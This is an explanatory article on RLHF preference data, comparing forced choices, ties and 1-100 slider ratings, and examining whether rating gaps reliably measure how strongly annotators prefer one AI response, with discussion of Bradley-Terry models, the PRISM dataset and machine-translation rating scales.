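# Continuous ratings and rating gaps as a measure of how firmly annotators prefer one AI response

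## How preference data is collected and what decisiveness means

Preference data records which AI responses people, called annotators, judge to be better. Chatbot developers use it where no test can mark an answer right or wrong, as with tone, clarity or the usefulness of advice. The standard method for training on this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect annotators' judgments and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

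Most annotators record only which of two responses is better. Some projects instead ask annotators to rate each response on a fine scale, such as 1 to 100, and treat the difference between the two ratings, called the rating gap, as a sign of how firm the preference is. Whether the gap reflects firmness depends on what goes into an annotator's judgment and what happens to that judgment afterwards.

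### From one comparison to a trained system

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained language models to summarise posts from the web forum Reddit. In one post, the writer asks for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. Two models each summarised this post, which served as the prompt. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and the writer's nerves. Summary B omits all three but mentions that he met the girl a few days ago.

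An annotator reads two summaries and picks one. In this project, annotators also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, because a reader who already knows the story tends to miss ambiguities. The dataset records the annotator's choice with the prompt and the two summaries. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the RLHF datasets open to analysis typically contain only a prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one.

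The reward model in this project was a copy of the summarising model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training pushed the number for A above the number for B, and did the same for thousands of other pairs. The reward model could then score summaries that no person had read. The researchers used it to score new summaries from the summarising model, and adjusted the summarising model towards those that scored well. They also penalised the summarising model for moving too far from its starting point, partly because a reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything in its training data.

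A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the annotator's choice. With r_A and r_B for the scores of the two responses, it reads:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

An S-shaped curve converts A's score minus B's into the probability that an annotator chooses A. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scored A 2 points above B, the penalty is 0.13 when the annotator chose A and 2.13 when she chose B.

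Lambert states that the formula assumes each response has a fixed underlying strength, which choices reflect with some noise. The scores also have their own units, so a 35-point gap on an annotator's slider doesn't correspond to any particular value of r_A − r_B until someone chooses a conversion.

### Four ways to record the same judgment

The annotator who prefers summary A could have recorded that preference in several formats. The entries below are invented, but all the formats are in use.

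| Format | Question put to the annotator | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which is better? | A |
| Choice with a tie option | Which is better, or are they about equal? | A |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and by how much? | A much better |
| Two continuous ratings | How good is each, from 1 to 100? | A: 82, B: 47 (gap of 35) |

A forced choice makes annotators pick a side even when they see no difference. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, avoids this by offering a tie option. Some graded scales also allow ties. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie at its centre and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, that rules out ties by having an even number of points. But in *Lecture 8*, the slides for a course on the subject, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected"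 before training and keeps ratings separately.

Continuous ratings are rarer. The best-known collection is PRISM, in which 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used the same slider in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, with its ends labelled "terrible" and "perfect", and also asked each participant to choose one response or declare a tie. Their data therefore includes both ratings and a choice from the same person for the same pair of responses.

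In the first three formats, the annotator compares the responses herself. With ratings, she scores each response, and subtracting the scores later gives the comparison. The gap doesn't show how highly she rated each response. For example, 82 and 47 give the same gap as 52 and 17, although the first annotator likes A and the second finds it mediocre. Ratings of 82 and 47 can still be reduced to a choice of A, but they can't be recovered from that choice because it records only which response she preferred, not by how much.

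### One-off collection

Large projects commonly use one-off collection, in which a single annotator judges each comparison once. They do this mainly to save money. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) states that most comparisons had only one labeller "for cost reasons". A second opinion would often have differed, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

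The Reddit project knowingly made the same trade. Where three annotators had judged the same pair, taking their most common answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one judgment per pair so that they could cover more pairs, and drew only 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, for calibration. One of their results gives that decision some support. When they discarded low-confidence judgments, the reward model got worse, even though those judgments were less useful than the rest. This does not settle whether a second judgment on an old pair is more useful than a first judgment on a new one.

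Estimates of the price per judgment vary widely. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67, based on a commercial labelling service's rate per word. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70, for work that took ten seconds to five minutes per pair. Lambert gives $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. The tasks and annotators differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but at any of these prices, collecting repeated judgments is expensive at scale. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small. At $1 per judgment, it would buy 500,000 comparisons with one judgment each, or about 55,000 with nine. Broukhim and colleagues needed roughly nine raters for their averaged ratings to reach good reliability for spoken responses and come near it for written ones.

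Some projects do pay several annotators to judge the same pair. For the main dataset of *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences among AI-generated images, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. Besides cost, the study's design can be an obstacle. In PRISM, participants rate the responses in their own conversations, so a second annotator would be judging somebody else's.

When each comparison is judged only once, nobody can count how often the annotator would have chosen B on another day, or how many of her colleagues would have. Any sign of how firm her preference was has to come from that one judgment, which is why rating gaps are attractive.

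### What decisiveness means

Decisiveness is how firmly an annotator favours one response over the other in a given comparison, regardless of which one they favour. If rating gaps reflect decisiveness, an annotator who rates the two responses 82 and 47 is more decisive than one who rates them 66 and 61.

Other researchers use the word "decisiveness" differently. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) played listeners two versions of a recording and let them answer "no preference". They define decisiveness as the share of answers that favour either version, which was 68%. This measure counts weak and strong preferences equally, and it can be high for a pair even when listeners split evenly over which version is better. Broukhim and colleagues call a pair decisive when the difference between its two average ratings, each from about nine raters,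 passes a threshold. This difference is a panel gap, which can be zero even when individual gaps are large. For example, if five annotators rate A and B at 90 and 40, and five others rate them at 40 and 90, the panel gap is zero although each person's gap is 50.

Even when a single annotator gives both ratings, a wide gap between them can have more than one cause. The cause that training is meant to capture is preference strength, or how much better one response is than the other for that annotator. For example, a recipe that gives the oven temperature is much more useful to a cook than one that omits it, so her ratings of the two should be far apart.

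An annotator may rate two responses far apart because she is sure which is better, even if the difference is small. If she checks two calculations and finds a slip in one, she has no doubt which is better, however little the slip affects the result. Strength of preference and confidence are easy to confuse, and collection forms are sometimes designed in ways that confuse them. The nine-point scale in the Reddit project asked annotators how confident they were that one summary was better, not how much better it was. In *Legend* (2024), which follows a scheme from Touvron and colleagues' 2023 work, the lowest grade was "Negligibly Better/Unsure". An annotator who is certain of a trivial difference therefore ticks the same box as one who suspects a big difference but can't tell which response is better.

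A rating gap may also reflect how much the prompt matters. A wrong dose of a child's medicine matters more than a wrong release date for a film, so an annotator may give the first a wider gap, although in both cases one response is plainly right and the other plainly wrong. A proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) relies on this kind of difference. Suppose two AI systems differ on only two prompts, and each system is better on one of them. Two people can agree about which response is better on each prompt and still want different systems, because they weigh the prompts differently. Any method that learns only from their choices on each prompt will give both people the same system, so one of them will not get the system they want. Ratings would help here only if annotators used the same scale across all prompts. With a slider that runs from "terrible" to "perfect", they may judge each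 prompt afresh and give both the wrong dose and the wrong date a 5.

The last source is how each annotator uses the scale, rather than the responses themselves. Some annotators give 95 to whatever they like and 10 to whatever they don't, while others keep everything between 55 and 75. The same opinion can then produce a gap of 85 from one person and 20 from another. The Reddit researchers set a separate confidence cut-off for each annotator, above which they expected her judgments to match their own 80% of the time, rather than assuming that a given number meant the same from everyone. These cut-offs would also reflect differences in skill, so they are at best indirect evidence of how annotators use the scale.

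The strength of a preference can differ greatly from the annotator's confidence in it. Suppose two responses are identical except that one corrects a typo. The annotator is certain which is better, but the difference is small, so she might rate them 80 and 78. Now suppose she compares two long medical answers that recommend different treatments, and she cannot check either. One of them may be far better than the other. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, but an annotator who doesn't skip still has to set the sliders. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the first answer is better by 50 points and a 40% chance that the second is better by 50 points, she could reasonably record either her best guess, a gap of 50, or the average over her doubt, 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a worse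 possibility for annotation in general, which is that some answers come from people who have no underlying preference at all.

The Bradley–Terry model would rank these two cases by how consistently annotators choose the same response. If they picked the corrected text 99 times in 100, the two scores would be 4.6 apart. If they picked the first medical answer 60 times in 100, the scores would be 0.4 apart. The slider ratings reverse this order, with a gap of 2 points for the typo and 10 to 50 points for the medical answers.

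## Why a single forced choice cannot show how strong a preference is

The Bradley–Terry formula can also convert the share of choices into a difference in scores. If annotators choose response A over response B in a share p of judgments, A's score exceeds B's by ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, a share of 73% gives a difference of about 1, and 95% gives about 3.

One judgment per pair is too few to estimate how often a response wins. Suppose A leads B by 1 point and, in another pair, C leads D by 3 points. In twenty judgments of each pair, A would win about 15 times and C about 19 times, and the formula would turn those counts back into leads of 1.1 and 2.9. With one judgment of each pair, there is a 70% chance that A and C both win. Each would then have a 100% share of wins, which the formula turns into an infinite lead. Even twenty judgments give only a rough estimate, because C would win all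 twenty about 38% of the time, and its estimated lead would then be infinite.

The formula works well on the Arena website because each chatbot takes part in many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. A reward model has to score individual responses, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. A dataset with N responses therefore has about N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

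### Two companies, one set of choices

More judgments would help only up to a point. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that relies on choices alone can always find the model its developer prefers, however many choices it receives. They assume a single developer with consistent preferences, so the result doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

The proof outlined earlier uses two AI systems that differ on only two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a medicine and the other asks for a poem. System 1 gives the better dose answer, and System 2 writes the better poem. Two companies, one making a tool for nurses and the other a writing assistant, agree with both judgments but value the prompts differently. The numbers below are invented.

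| Company | Value of the better dose answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing tool | 10 | 1 | System 1, by 9 |
| Writing assistant | 1 | 10 | System 2, by 9 |

Annotators at both companies choose System 1's dose answer and System 2's poem. The two datasets are identical, so a training method that uses only this data must return the same system to both companies, and that system is wrong for one of them. Asking the annotators again doesn't help, because their answers never change.

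The proof also assumes that the two systems are the only ones available. If a third system gave the better dose answer and wrote the better poem, both companies would want it, and the choices would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training does involve trade-offs between prompts. They ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, and tracked the model's error on 100 held-out comparisons. The average error fell, but the error rose on 27% of the prompts. A better method might have avoided some of these increases.

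Relying on choices can make the trained model much worse. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe training as deciding which of a model's existing strategies to use for which questions, when the model can't always tell which strategy suits a question. They prove that any method trained on choices will, in some cases, fall short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free choices.

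In their simplest example, the best strategy overall never comes first on any single question. A version with two strategies and invented numbers shows how a strategy can lose most comparisons and still be better. Suppose a model can either answer directly or stop to check its work. Checking makes two answers worse by 0.1 each, because the extra steps are tedious to read, but improves a third by 0.9. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, yet checking is worth 0.7 more in total.

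Zhao and colleagues tested whether annotators would penalise this kind of checking. For each of 50 questions, they asked the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose, as an annotator would, between two correct answers, only one of which went back over its own steps. The model chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. Human annotators might choose differently, and since both answers were always correct, the test left out cases where checking would have prevented a wrong answer.

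These worst-case results prove that choices can lead training to the wrong model, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary datasets.

### When choice frequencies mislead

In the two-company proof, annotators always choose the better response. Real annotators waver, and under the Bradley–Terry model their wavering reveals how strong a preference is. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that a system can learn nearly optimal behaviour from choices if its developers know the formula that links score differences to choice probabilities. Their method averages the answers to many repeats of the same comparison, which is impossible when each comparison is collected only once. It also works only if annotators are inconsistent. If they always pick the better response, however small its lead, Wang and colleagues show that the choices may not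 determine the best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar result. Error-free comparisons carry strictly less information than direct scores, while comparisons with the right kind of noise can be enough in a fixed environment.

Whitfill and Slocum object that even perfectly measured choice frequencies can misrepresent how strong a preference is. They compare fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Annotators would choose the improved response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements equal weight.

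The model can distinguish between shares near 100%, since 99% corresponds to a lead of 4.6 and 99.9% to a lead of 6.9. But a hundred judgments would contain about one dissenting choice in the first case and usually none in the second, so a few careless clicks would obscure the difference. There is also no reason to expect the medical correction to have the higher share, because anyone can see a spelling error, whereas an annotator without medical training could miss the dangerous advice.

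The scores need a common unit across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of scores express the same preferences between models only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. The constants don't affect Bradley–Terry training, which uses only differences between responses to the same prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Keeping the multiplier the same is harder, because the training assumes that a given difference in value makes annotators equally inconsistent on every prompt. If they are more consistent about spelling than about medicine, the reward model will overstate the importance of spelling.

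The estimated strength of a preference also depends on the exact shape of the formula that links scores to choices. Suppose annotators choose B over A 70% of the time, C over B 80% of the time, and C over A 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these shares if B scores 0.85 more than A and C scores 1.39 more than B. A formula with a different shape could fit them equally well with B scoring 1 more than A and C scoring 3 more than B. Now compare a system that always gives B with one that gives C 30% of the time and A otherwise. If A's score is 0, the system that always gives B has the higher average under the first set of scores, 0.85 to 0.67, but the other system has the higher average under the second, 1.2 to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain even when only two formulas are possible.

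Zhao and colleagues add that developers usually cannot verify the formula. One of their proofs uses a variant in which the probability of choosing A is A's value divided by the sum of the two values. That probability is 80% whether the values are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.08 and 0.02, although the second difference is a tenth as large. Choices that follow this variant can lead to a poor model, no matter how many are collected.

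### Learning strength from similar comparisons

A reward model learns from all the pairs together, which considerably weakens the case against collecting only one judgement per pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs of recipes differ only in whether the recipe gives the oven temperature, and annotators judge each pair once. If they choose the recipe with the temperature in 950 pairs, a model that recognises the shared feature can learn that it adds about 3 points to a recipe's score. Suppose another 1,000 pairs differ only in whether the ingredients appear as a bulleted list, and annotators choose the list in 730 of them. The model can learn that the list adds about 1 point. It has then recovered two different preference strengths from single judgements.

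Whitfill and Slocum are therefore right that one judgment of a pair can't, by itself, reveal how often annotators would choose a response. Across a dataset, though, judgments of other pairs can make up for the missing repeats. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a sports team's ability from its line-up and funding before it has played many matches. They prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, likewise note that without a separate signal of strength, a model trained in the standard way can learn strength only by generalising between comparisons.

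In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated 32,768 comparisons by an artificial annotator whose preferences they knew. A reward model trained on the choices recovered those preferences closely. The conditions were ideal, since the items were just numbers between −10 and 10 and the annotator followed the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. When they made the annotator's behaviour differ from what the model assumed, training could produce badly tuned models.

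The recipe example is also a favorable case because it assumes that the pairs in each group are alike, that the model picks out the feature that matters, and that annotators waver in the way the formula predicts. In practice, leaving out the oven temperature may ruin a soufflé but hardly matter for a tray of roast potatoes. A model that lumps the two together will learn an average strength that is wrong for both. For a pair unlike anything in the data, the predicted strength is an extrapolation not checked against any annotator's choices.

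Generalising doesn't overturn the theorem either, because the nursing company's annotators and the writing company's annotators would also make the same choices on every similar dose question and every similar poem. A reward model would therefore learn the same thing from either company's data, unless the annotators wavered in a way that reflected what each company valued. Any estimate of preference strength would then rest partly on an assumption about how people choose.

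Trained reward models do pick up some information about strength. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority's choices in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. On held-out pairs, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 79% where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 66% where most annotators had called a tie. But where annotators disagreed about the winner, it favoured one response about as heavily as where they agreed. Training on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's didn't fix this.

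### Ties and second opinions

A tie option lets a single judgment carry a little more information. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, adapt a 1967 version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a number θ controls how readily annotators call a tie:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A)/(exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B))

Swapping the two scores gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability goes to ties. If θ is 3, a response with a lead of 1 wins about 48% of the time, ties 42% and loses 11%. With a lead of 3, it wins 87% of the time, ties 11% and loses 2%. A tie is therefore almost four times as likely with the smaller lead, so a single tie is some evidence of a weak preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) also considers an alternative from 1970 that similarly makes ties more likely when scores are close. However,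 a win still doesn't show whether the margin was narrow or wide.

Removing the tie option also distorts the estimates. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators who would have called a tie pick at random when they have to choose. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would then shrink the lead of 1 to 0.77 and the lead of 3 to 2.54, even with unlimited data. They had no human-labelled dataset with ties to test this on, and real annotators may not pick at random.

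Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to record a tie unless one response is significantly better. They expect this to work only for tasks where a coarse measure of success, such as pass or fail, is enough. Allowing ties wouldn't help the nursing and writing companies if both see a clear winner on each prompt.

Asking several annotators to judge the same pair shows what share of them prefer each response. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) convert these votes into a score from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice, so a nine-to-one vote scores 0.8. They describe this score as the strength of preference of the group as a whole. They considered it too expensive to have people re-annotate existing datasets, so they generated the extra votes with a language model.

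A group's vote doesn't show how firmly each annotator prefers a response. If 15 of 20 annotators choose A, all 20 may be close to indifferent, or 15 may be certain of A and five certain of B. A single annotator who chose A 15 times out of 20 would also produce a 75% share. The formula gives A a lead of 1.1 in all three cases.

A dataset with one judgment per pair cannot show whether choices vary because annotators differ from one another or because individual annotators are undecided. The usual justification for the Bradley–Terry model, as Sun and colleagues describe it, assumes that each annotator would always give the same answer to a given pair, so chance enters only through which annotator gets the pair. Dumoulin and colleagues apply the same formula to a single annotator who sometimes chooses A and sometimes B.

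There is good evidence that many disagreements are between people with firm views. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The figure was 15% in HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 and a gap of at least 2 counted as significant. The researchers examined samples of disagreements by hand and traced most to differences in taste or to prompts with more than one reasonable reading. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who wants a thorough guide and one who wants a quick answer can each be sure of their choice.

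Which response wins can also depend on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in a subset of MultiPref, the expert majority and the crowd-worker majority picked opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. The two groups disagreed about as often when the models behind the responses were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. This suggests that near-ties don't explain most of the disagreement, although two models of very different quality can produce similar responses to a given prompt.

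### What ratings would have to add

Choices alone don't determine how strong a preference is, and slider ratings don't necessarily supply the missing information. In theory, training might need only a little more information than the choices provide. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a fixed factor by adding a small number of numerical judgments to the choices. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. But those judgments have to track the true values, and the researchers leave open how to collect and calibrate them.

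Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary ratings are good enough, because a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 is not meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5. Their remedy needs a unit that means the same thing on every prompt, so that one improvement of 5 is worth exactly five improvements of 1. They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response. A slider with 100 positions would not solve the problem, because finer steps don't create a common unit.

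If annotators judge each prompt separately, those at both companies might rate the dose answers 90 and 40 and the poems 85 and 35. The companies would have the same ratings as well as the same choices, with a gap of 50 on each prompt, so a training method would still have to produce the same system for both. The ratings would help only if the nursing company's annotators left a larger gap between the dose answers than between the poems, and the writing company's annotators did the reverse.

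## How continuous ratings are collected and turned into gaps

The way a project collects ratings partly determines whether annotators leave a wider gap when more is at stake. A gap of 35 can come from rating two responses side by side, from rating them an hour apart, or from carefully rating one at 85 and never moving the other's slider from 50.

### Rating responses in PRISM

To collect ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 participants, 1,396 of whom went on to talk to language models. The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. They set no rules for what counts as a good response and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers.

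Suppose a participant asks for a quick dinner recipe. The website sends her request to four models picked at random from the 21, drops any that fail or take longer than 30 seconds, and shows the remaining responses together. She rates each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number that her slider position represents.

The model with the highest score writes two responses to each of her later messages, and the website picks a model at random if scores tie. The two responses differ because the model generates text with some randomness. She rates them in the same way and has to continue for at least one turn after the first. In total, participants rated 68,371 responses to 27,172 messages.

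Ratings after the opening turn were higher on average and closer together. Kirk and colleagues expected this because each participant was by then rating similar responses from a model they already liked. Pooling all the turns therefore produces many small gaps that come from the design of the conversation.

The researchers preferred ratings to choices because a scale encourages subjective judgment and lets participants express how strongly they prefer a response. Ratings can be converted into rankings, so others can also use the dataset to compare the two. The researchers accepted that rating is more demanding, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

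PRISM also labels responses as "chosen", but participants never made a separate choice. Kirk and colleagues labelled the highest-rated response as chosen and broke ties at random. The website's wording makes this easy to miss, because after each conversation it asked participants why they "chose" their top-rated response over the others. The label can't be used to check the ratings, since it would match them even if a participant had moved the sliders at random. Testing whether gaps agree with choices requires participants to give both ratings and choices, as they did in the study by Broukhim and colleagues.

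The ratings decided which model the participant talked to next, so Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some people gave a bad model a high score because an offensive or controversial one would be more interesting to talk to. They suggest it might have been better, in hindsight, to make participants rank the responses, to collect both rankings and ratings despite the extra effort, or to ask participants how much they would pay.

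### From two ratings to a gap

If an annotator rates response A at a and response B at b, the signed gap is

d = a − b

She prefers A if d is positive and B if d is negative. The size of the gap, |d|, might show how decisive she is. A project can keep that number, or it can count the pair as a tie if |d| falls below a cut-off. The table applies three cut-offs to three invented pairs.

| Ratings of A and B | Signed gap | Cut-off of 0 | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 10 |
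|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 and 47 | 35 | A | A | A |
| 71 and 68 | 3 | A | Tie | Tie |
| 55 and 55 | 0 | Tie | Tie | Tie |

With a cut-off of 0, only equal ratings produce a tie. Every preference keeps its direction, but gaps of 35 and 3 both become "A", so the record contains no more information than a choice with a tie option would. A cut-off of 5 also turns the second pair into a tie, which discards the annotator's slight preference for A. Raising the cut-off to 10 changes nothing for these three pairs, but it would turn ratings of 64 and 57 into a tie. If the developer leaves ties out of training, cut-offs of 5 and 10 each remove two of the three comparisons. Gaps of 35 and 12 get the same label under all three cut-offs, so a project can distinguish them only if it keeps the numbers.

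The usual reason for a cut-off is that annotators don't place sliders exactly. Suppose an annotator's ratings vary around her considered opinion with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each response. The gap between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 7, because it includes the errors in both. A true gap of 3 would have the wrong sign about a third of the time, and a true gap of 10 about 8% of the time. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 when they ranked PRISM's models.

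A cut-off can also discard preferences that the annotator is sure about. In the earlier typo example, the annotator was certain which text was better but rated them 80 and 78. A cut-off of 5 would record that as a tie, just as it would if she couldn't decide.

When the annotator rates four responses at once, subtracting the ratings in each pair gives six gaps. If the ratings are 82, 71, 68 and 47, the gaps are 11, 14, 35, 3, 24 and 21. Any three gaps measured from the same response determine the other three, so the six gaps aren't separate pieces of evidence. If she had carelessly rated the best response 92 instead of 82, three of the six gaps would have grown by 10.

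### The handle, the numbers and the labels

PRISM's scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100. The peaks at 1 and 100 come from participants who pushed the slider to one end, and Kirk and colleagues attribute the peak at 50 to sliders that participants didn't move. Two untouched sliders give a gap of 0, which looks the same as a deliberate tie. One untouched slider next to a rating of 82 gives a gap of 32, which looks like a clear preference.

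A survey designer can avoid false 50s by hiding the handle until the respondent clicks on the line. *Where Should I Start?*, which tested different starting positions in web surveys, found that hiding the handle left relatively more questions unanswered on 101-point scales than on 7- or 21-point scales. For rating gaps, missing ratings still seem better than false 50s, because a developer can see a missing rating and leave the pair out, while a false 50 looks like any other score.

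The starting position may also influence people who do move the slider, though the evidence is mixed. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) found that the starting position affected answers in two surveys of University of Trento students, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents. *Where Should I Start?* found no significant or consistent effect on 7- and 21-point scales. If the handle's position raised both ratings by 5 points, the gap would stay the same. If it drew every rating a tenth of the way towards 50, ratings of 82 and 47 would become 78.8 and 47.3, and the gap would shrink from 35 to 31.5.

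Designers often confuse visual analogue scales with sliders, according to Funke (2016), in *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales*. On a visual analogue scale in the strict sense, the respondent clicks anywhere on an empty line, whereas a slider has a handle to drag. Funke found that sliders performed substantially worse. Kirk and colleagues call PRISM's scale a visual analogue scale, but the ratings left at the starting value of 50 show that it worked as a slider. Good results for empty lines therefore can't be assumed to hold for PRISM.

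*Sliders for the Smart* (Funke, Reips and Thomas, 2011) found that the odds of a respondent abandoning the survey were 6.9 times as high with sliders as with radio buttons, and that answers took substantially longer. These problems were especially common among people with less than average education. Annotators who need to finish to get paid, as PRISM's participants did, have more reason to continue. But those who find the slider awkward may place it carelessly, which would be harder to detect than quitting.

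Hiding the number has clearer support. Maineri and colleagues found that respondents gave more rounded scores when they could see the number. Rounding to the nearest ten would turn ratings of 71 and 68 into a tie at 70, but it would turn 66 and 64 into 70 and 60, widening the gap from 2 to 10. PRISM's scores are smooth between the three peaks, and Kirk and colleagues think hiding the numbers may be why. They hid the numbers mainly so that participants wouldn't anchor on one or tie their scores to those from earlier conversations.

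The labels at the ends of the scale determine what the gap measures. Suppose two recipes are equally well written, but one leaves out the oven temperature. On a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", the annotator should rate them far apart. If she is rating how far she agrees that the text is fluent English, she should give both the same score. An overall label leaves her to decide how much the temperature matters compared with the writing, which is useful if the goal is to measure her preference. However, two annotators with equal gaps may have had different faults in mind.

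### What machine translation found about rating scales

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have gone back and forth between ratings and comparisons. WMT, a yearly contest between translation systems, started in 2006 with scores from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning the translation preserves). *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) criticises the definitions of these scores as vague. For example, an adequacy score of 3 meant "much meaning". According to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), judges found it hard to distinguish "much meaning" from "most meaning", so the organisers replaced the scores with rankings. Judges agreed more on rankings, but rankings didn't show how much the translations differed.

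The contest then turned to direct assessment, in which a judge rates each translation on a 100-point slider. The ratings show how much better one translation is than another, and judges don't have to compare every pair of systems, which would mean 66 pairs for twelve systems and 276 for twenty-four. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), direct assessment became WMT's official measure in 2017, after work that included a 2013 comparison of judges' consistency on a five-point scale and a scale from 1 to 100. Researchers have since used it for video captions and, in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024), for chat systems.

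A finer scale can record differences that a coarse one loses. If a five-point scale divides the range from 1 to 100 into equal bands, ratings of 80 and 61 both become 4, so a gap of 19 disappears. Ratings of 81 and 80 become 5 and 4, so a gap of 1 becomes a full point. The finer scale helps only if annotators can use it consistently. *LENS* (2022), which introduces an automatic measure of how well a system simplifies text, cites earlier evidence that annotators are more consistent with one another on continuous scales.

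*LENS* also compares the two kinds of scale on simplified texts from two people and four models. The rankings were similar, but the differences between systems weren't always proportionate. On both scales, annotators rated the output of the model MUSS as simpler than that of the model T5-3B. MUSS led by 0.31 on a scale from −2 to 2, or about 8% of the range, and by 14.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 15%. These are averages over many texts, and the two simplicity scales may differ in more than their number of points.

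The strongest result in favour of continuous ratings comes from *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, in which Graham, Baldwin and colleagues repeated part of WMT's 2012 contest with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers gave their ratings on a slider that started in the centre and had marks at the middle and quarter points but no numbers. With the same number of judgments, the difference between Spanish-to-English systems was statistically significant for 69.7% of pairs using the ratings, against 19.7% using the original rankings. For English to Spanish, the figures were 65.5% and 16.4%.

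The scale is probably not the only reason for the better results. The original judges were largely researchers who had entered the contest, whereas Graham and colleagues used crowd workers and kept only the reliable ones (94 of 319 for Spanish-to-English adequacy). They also adjusted for each worker's scale use before averaging. Most importantly for rating gaps, each system's score was an average of hundreds of ratings. Graham and colleagues expect individual ratings to contain random errors that cancel out in the average, and they state that scoring a single translation accurately requires repeated assessments. Their result is therefore good evidence for averaged ratings, but it doesn't show that one annotator's gap on one pair is accurate.

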